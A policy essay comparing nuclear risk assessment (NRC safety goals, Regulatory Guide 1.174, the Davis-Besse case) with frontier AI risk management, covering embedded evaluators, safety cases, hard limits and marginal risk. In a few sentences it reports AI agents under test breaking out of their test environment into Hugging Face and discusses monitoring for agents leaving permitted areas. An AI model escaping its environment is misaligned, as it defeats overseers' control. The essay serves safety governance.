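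In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host "embedded evaluators" from outside organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators might see much that testers working from outside can't, including how a company uses a model before release and how many test runs end without trouble.

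David G. Victor, a professor of public policy, compares the proposal in the L.A. Times with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants through the institute. He argues that this made the industry safer, and that embedded evaluators would do a similar job but lack the independence they need. He sits on the institute's advisory board, which may affect his view of it, but his concern about independence is fair, because an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to upset it.

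The nuclear arrangement may also be hard for AI companies to copy. In 1979 American power companies mostly served separate territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much that would help take its customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Victor expects few of them to lend out key staff, and suggests that an independent body hire its own engineers.

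Embedded evaluators would also need a standard to evaluate against. Until a shared one exists, they can mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, and California's law works in much the same way. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because developers can be fined for breaking promises they write themselves, they also have a reason to keep those promises vague. The EU's Code goes further by calling for independent outside evaluations of developers' models, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

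Reviewers could apply most of the NRC's reasons for an audit to AI before an AI standard exists. They could question the two SaferAI scenarios in which AI lowers the estimated damage, just as they would question a finding that disconnecting a pump makes a reactor safer. An auditor with access to AISI's and OpenAI's records could ask why the two organizations' tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders.

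## Deciding what an uncertain number can be used for

Even after reviewers approve a reactor's PRA, its estimate of core damage frequency might be several times too high or too low. A regulator could use that estimate to license a plant, judge a change to a plant, choose which safeguards to pay for, set other rules, or tell the public how much danger it faces. Some of these uses need a much more accurate number than others, and the NRC has treated them differently.

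### How the 1986 policy dealt with uncertainty

The Commission argued in 1986 that calculating a risk reveals uncertainty that already exists. It told its staff to compare the mean of the estimated range with the health objectives, since the mean is the right figure for comparing expected deaths. It asked for sensitivity studies, in which analysts change a doubtful assumption and see how far the result moves. It also wanted the results supported by deterministic arguments, which are engineering rules that a plant must meet however unlikely the accident is. For example, after the largest cooling pipe breaks, the emergency system must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

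When the range is very wide, a few high values can dominate the mean and make it misleading, as the earthquake estimates for Peach Bottom showed. In a 1996 letter that Callan attached to his paper, the advisory committee warned against relying on the mean in such cases and advised the staff to find out why the range was so wide.

The Commission ruled out using the goals as the sole basis for a licensing decision, though risk information could be one factor. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) described the safety goals as "not limits, but goals" in a draft revision that the Commission didn't adopt.

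In practice, the goals did more to limit the regulator. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use them in deciding how far to go when proposing safety improvements. Under the NRC's Backfit Rule, the staff generally have to show that a new requirement for existing plants would substantially increase protection at a justified cost. That is hard to show if the plants already seem to meet the goals. A risk estimate that is too low could therefore stop a useful improvement, even though nobody would have trusted the same estimate enough to license a plant.

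### Asselstine's objection

Commissioner James Asselstine approved the 1986 policy but wrote separately that it didn't go far enough. He wanted it to require that fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents breach the containment. His colleagues thought the analysis of containments too uncertain to support such a limit. Asselstine called this inconsistent, because the Commission was relying on the same uncertain analysis for its other criteria.

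He had a strong case, because deaths near a plant depend mostly on whether the containment holds, and an analyst can't calculate the risk of death without estimating how likely the containment is to fail. His limit also follows from two figures already under discussion. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large release may occur only once in a million, the containment can fail in at most one in 100 core-damage accidents.

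The Commission could have defended its choice with an argument unrelated to uncertainty. A limit on total risk alone would let a plant with very rare core damage have a weaker containment, and a separate limit would take that flexibility away.

An uncertain input is a problem only if its plausible values lead to different decisions. A doubtful containment estimate, for example, doesn't matter when a plant would meet the objective even with no working containment. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 in a million per year, and assume that every accident leads to a large early release that kills a near neighbour one time in 20. The neighbour's yearly risk of death is then 2.5 in 10 million, half the limit of 5 in 10 million.

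### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC relies on risk numbers most openly when an operator wants to change a plant. It has judged such requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174 since 1998. In the current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a change has to meet five conditions:

- It complies with existing regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
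- It preserves defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the condition on the increase in risk has numerical limits, one for core damage and one for large early releases, and a change must satisfy both.

| Increase in core damage, per reactor-year | Increase in large early releases, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
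|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in a million | Under 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 in a million | 1 to 10 in 10 million | Considers it only if total core damage is below 100 in a million and total large early releases are below 10 in a million |
| Over 10 in a million | Over 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases as long as plants remained adequately safe. It chose the stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and because safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

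The boundaries between the bands are deliberately blurry. A result near a boundary gets a closer review, and an operator can argue that a result slightly over it should count as under, for example because part of the analysis was pessimistic. If a result is far below the boundary, a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions may be enough. But where the operator can approve a change without asking the NRC, it must treat the boundaries as strict limits.

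### A decision under the guide

The hypothetical plant from the blackout example has 72 hours to repair a diesel generator before it must start shutting down. Its operator asks for 14 days so that it can overhaul one generator a year while the reactor runs instead of during a refuelling shutdown.

With both generators in service, blackouts cause core damage at a rate of 0.6 in a million per reactor-year. With one out, the rate is 60 in a million. Fourteen days a year at the higher rate add

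(60 − 0.6) × 14/365 = 2.3 in a million

which is in the middle band. If the plant's total core damage frequency is 50 in a million, about the American average, the NRC can consider the request.

Reviewers would then test the doubtful inputs, such as the assumption that the generators never fail for a shared reason. If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, the total risk from blackouts rises almost sixfold, as in the earlier calculation. But the increase from the overhaul falls only from 2.3 to 2.2 in a million, because a shared cause can't disable two generators when one is already dismantled. The remaining generator would have to fail more than four times as often as assumed for the request to reach the top band.

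The change in risk can be much better known than the total risk if the uncertain parts of the model affect both configurations about equally or don't affect the difference at all. The NRC suggests designing a change to avoid the parts of the plant that the PRA doesn't cover well.

The decision also depends on effects that the calculation leaves out. Moving the overhaul out of the refuelling shutdown probably lowers the risk during shutdowns, and the operator may argue that this counts in its favour. It should also consider harms, such as extra work for the crew. If it rents a spare generator that works nine times in ten, the calculated increase in risk falls to about 0.2 in a million, which is in the lowest band. The NRC has a companion guide with further tests for repair times.

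A decision about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how the method can fail. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. The operator asked to keep running until mid-February, and the staff agreed after considering the guide's conditions. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. The General Accounting Office concluded in 2004 that the staff's risk estimate had been too low but still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

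Part of the error arose because the estimate covered cracked nozzles but not a corroded lid. But the staff also used their discretion to accept a number above the threshold. When thresholds aren't strict, regulators can allow for what a model leaves out, but they can also overlook a result they don't like.

### Licensing an AI system

A regulator can't license a frontier AI system by checking its estimated risk against a limit, because an estimate that leaves out scenarios can't show that the system complies. The NRC had much better estimates for reactors and still never licensed one on that comparison alone.

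One alternative is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that British regulators required for Sizewell B. A developer might argue that a model can't do the harmful thing even if it tries, that safeguards would stop it, or that it reliably behaves as intended. The developer then presents evidence for each step, and a reviewer looks for gaps. Numbers can support individual steps. In the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices, engineers can check the claim that it can't lose more than $200,000 a day by testing the payment program.

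A safety case makes a developer connect its tests to a conclusion, which a list of benchmark scores doesn't do. But there is no agreed scale for judging when the argument is strong enough, and the developer writes the case to show that its product is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

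Another alternative is a hard limit on a specified outcome, such as a rule that agents must never leave their test environment. Like the temperature limit for reactor fuel, it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. One confirmed case is enough to show a violation, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been one. Compliance is harder to show, because even after 10,000 clean test runs, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of three breaches per 10,000 runs. A hard limit therefore works best when it includes a required response, such as suspending similar tests until the developer has found the cause.

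Hard limits also need an outcome that people can recognise. "Never leave the test environment" is fairly clear, but with "never help a terrorist", reviewers would disagree about whether helping with chemistry homework breaks the rule.

### Marginal risk

Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists, much as the NRC judges a change to a plant. This is useful for AI because some of the worst uncertainties cancel out in the comparison. If one model multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.4 and another multiplies it by 2.1, successful attacks by novices are 50 percent more frequent with the second model, whether ten people or ten thousand are trying. A developer can therefore choose the safer model without knowing the number of attackers, but would need that number to decide whether either model is safe enough.

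How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. If a comparable model is already free to download, withholding a new one may protect nobody. But if each model only has to be about as safe as the last, small increases compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent in total. If three companies each use the other two as the baseline, all three can increase the risk together while each reports adding very little.

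The NRC guards against this by asking operators near the limits to report the cumulative effect of earlier changes, and by checking the total before it allows more than a very small increase. An AI developer could report the increase since a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, instead of since the previous model. That would prevent the drift but require a lasting record of what people could do with the old models.

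### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly limit the harm people care about, but are harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

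A company would start with the harm it wants to limit, as in the Bayesian network example, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Testers would then check only for that ability. The company could also look at the risk estimate directly, but as one consideration among several. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

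They give several reasons for having the risk threshold. A company that has named its limit in advance can't as easily decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers, and can replace a safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stays below the limit. Against the threshold, they list the difficulty of estimating AI risks, the incentive to produce low estimates, and the hard choices in weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. They think regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate people to make those choices.

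The nuclear record supports using a number to help set other rules, but not as their only basis. In its 1996 letter, the advisory committee noted that the health objectives alone could justify a core damage frequency above one in 1,000, but it wanted to keep the target at one in 10,000. A target based only on the health objectives would have relied heavily on containments and evacuations to keep people alive after frequent accidents.

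The proposal's "inform, not determine" approach leaves a company free to ignore an inconvenient estimate, which undercuts the claim that a threshold prevents motivated reasoning. The NRC's guide suggests a fix. It lets only the regulator treat a boundary as approximate, and an operator that approves its own changes must treat it as strict. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so by the same logic they should have the least discretion.

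The effect of a limit also depends on its unit, such as a flight hour or a model release. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so the number of accidents can rise as people fly more. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. If ten companies each made four releases a year, and each release added 0.01 percentage points, the total would rise by 0.4 points in a year, or one in 250, even though every company had kept to its limit. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but governments would then have to divide it among competing companies.

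Some regulators use two limits. Britain treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee's 1980 trial goals also paired an upper limit with a stricter goal. This arrangement suits estimates that are uncertain by a factor of three or ten, but it would help less with AI. In the survey of biological risk described earlier, the middle half of the forecasts spanned a factor of 200, which is wider than the factor of 100 between Britain's two limits.

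### What developers say about risk in 2026

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define the thresholds by capabilities or safeguards instead of probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes emerging safety practices for frontier AI as often misaligned with established risk management. Under established practice, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk when planning, before it analyses the risk.

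Anthropic states its conclusions in words, such as its "very low" rating for the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5. Words can reflect how little anyone knows, and readers can see whether the rating goes up or down, but they can't tell whether "very low" means one in 100 or one in a million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dealt with this problem by defining its terms, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be alarming, so an AI developer has good reason to state its own definitions.

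OpenAI has called for safety cases before training continues. Some of the danger arises before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a review just before launch would have come too late. Such a safety case would have to cover what a partly trained model might do inside the company and be updated as the model's abilities grew. It could also give probabilities for parts of the argument, such as the chance that monitoring catches an agent that leaves its permitted area. But if no reviewer could stop the training, the safety case would be another document in which a company explains its own decision.

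The NRC's experience with its 1975 press release suggests some caution about headline numbers. In 1986 the Commission was more careful, writing that it was discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths" and would never regard a death from a nuclear plant as routine. An AI developer that published a probability would need to say what it covered, how wide the range was and what the analysts had left out. Otherwise, journalists would reasonably report the single figure as the whole risk.

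### One range, two decisions

Even a very wide range of estimates can be enough to make some decisions. In the biological risk survey, for example, the median forecast of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent.

Suppose a safeguard, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, would cut the chance of an outbreak by a tenth, and that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion.

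| Chance of an outbreak in a year | Expected loss | Value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 0.3% | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying at every value in the table, so the forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. A forecaster would have to put the chance below 0.002 percent to oppose buying it.

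If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, it is worth buying only if the chance of an outbreak is above 0.1 percent. That threshold is well inside the range of forecasts, so they don't settle whether to buy it. A decision-maker could use the mean forecast, but a few high answers might determine it. Because of the uncertainties, the advisory committee's 1980 proposal would have let regulators require spending of up to twice the expected reduction in economic losses. Here that rule would lower the threshold to 0.05 percent, which is still inside the range. The useful next step would be to find out why the forecasters disagree, or to look for a cheaper safeguard.

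The safeguard's effect is uncertain too. If it cut the chance of an outbreak by only 1 percent, even the $2 million version would lose money at the lowest forecast. The first decision is settled only if the reduction is really about 10 percent.

Ranking two safeguards against the same danger is easier, because the number of attackers affects both equally. A filter that stops 30 percent of attempts beats one that stops 10 percent at the same price, however many attempts there are. But a company choosing between protecting small firms from ransomware and preventing biological attacks has to compare the two dangers, so the full uncertainty in each one matters.

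### The case for numbers

Koessler and colleagues point out that a company necessarily accepts some level of risk whenever it decides to release a model. This is true even if the company refuses to calculate the risk, but if it never writes the level down, nobody can ask whether it is reasonable. Two managers may agree that a risk is "low" when one means one chance in 100 and the other means one in 100,000. They may discover this only when they have to give a number, and they can then find the step in their reasoning where they disagree.

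A calculation also shows which uncertainties are worth reducing. In the overhaul example, engineers could improve the estimate by studying the remaining generator and the grid, and could ignore shared causes. In the biological example, $100 million might depend on whether the chance is above or below 0.1 percent, so research that narrowed the forecasts could pay for itself. The total doesn't have to be accurate for these purposes, as long as the assumptions are written down and people use the result only for questions it is suited to.

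An uncertain number is most useful when the analysts publish the work behind it. If a company hides its scenarios and sources, outsiders can't correct its number and may be better off with a plain description of the safeguards.

### The case against numbers

Critics can reply that people rarely repeat a published number with its assumptions. A range from 0.005 to 1 percent becomes "0.3 percent" in a summary, then "below the 0.5 percent limit" in a decision. The figure then looks like a measurement rather than a set of guesses, whereas a vague word would at least remind people that the evidence is imprecise.

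A limit also gives analysts a reason to push the estimate down, and they can do this without lying. Suppose a risk is the product of five inputs set by judgment, each uncertain by a factor of two or more. An analyst can lower each input by a third and stay well within its plausible range. The product falls to (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent of its original value, so a risk first estimated at seven times the limit now passes. Reviewers who check the inputs one by one would find nothing clearly wrong unless they noticed that all five are on the low side.

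The worst problem may be that a numerical limit rewards companies for leaving out risks. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous systems. One models three scenarios and reports a total risk of 2 in 10,000, while the other models twelve and reports 6 in 10,000. Under a limit of 3 in 10,000, only the less thorough company passes, and the other company's analysts learn that looking for more dangers delays their product.

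The nuclear industry faced the same incentive, and the NRC responded with a shared standard, peer reviewers, and a requirement that operators address whatever their models leave out. The closer an estimate is to the limit, the more convincing the operator's explanation of those omissions has to be. An AI regulator without a shared standard could still make companies report on an agreed set of scenarios, so that no company gained by leaving one out. The totals would still be incomplete, but they would omit the same scenarios, so the regulator could at least compare them.
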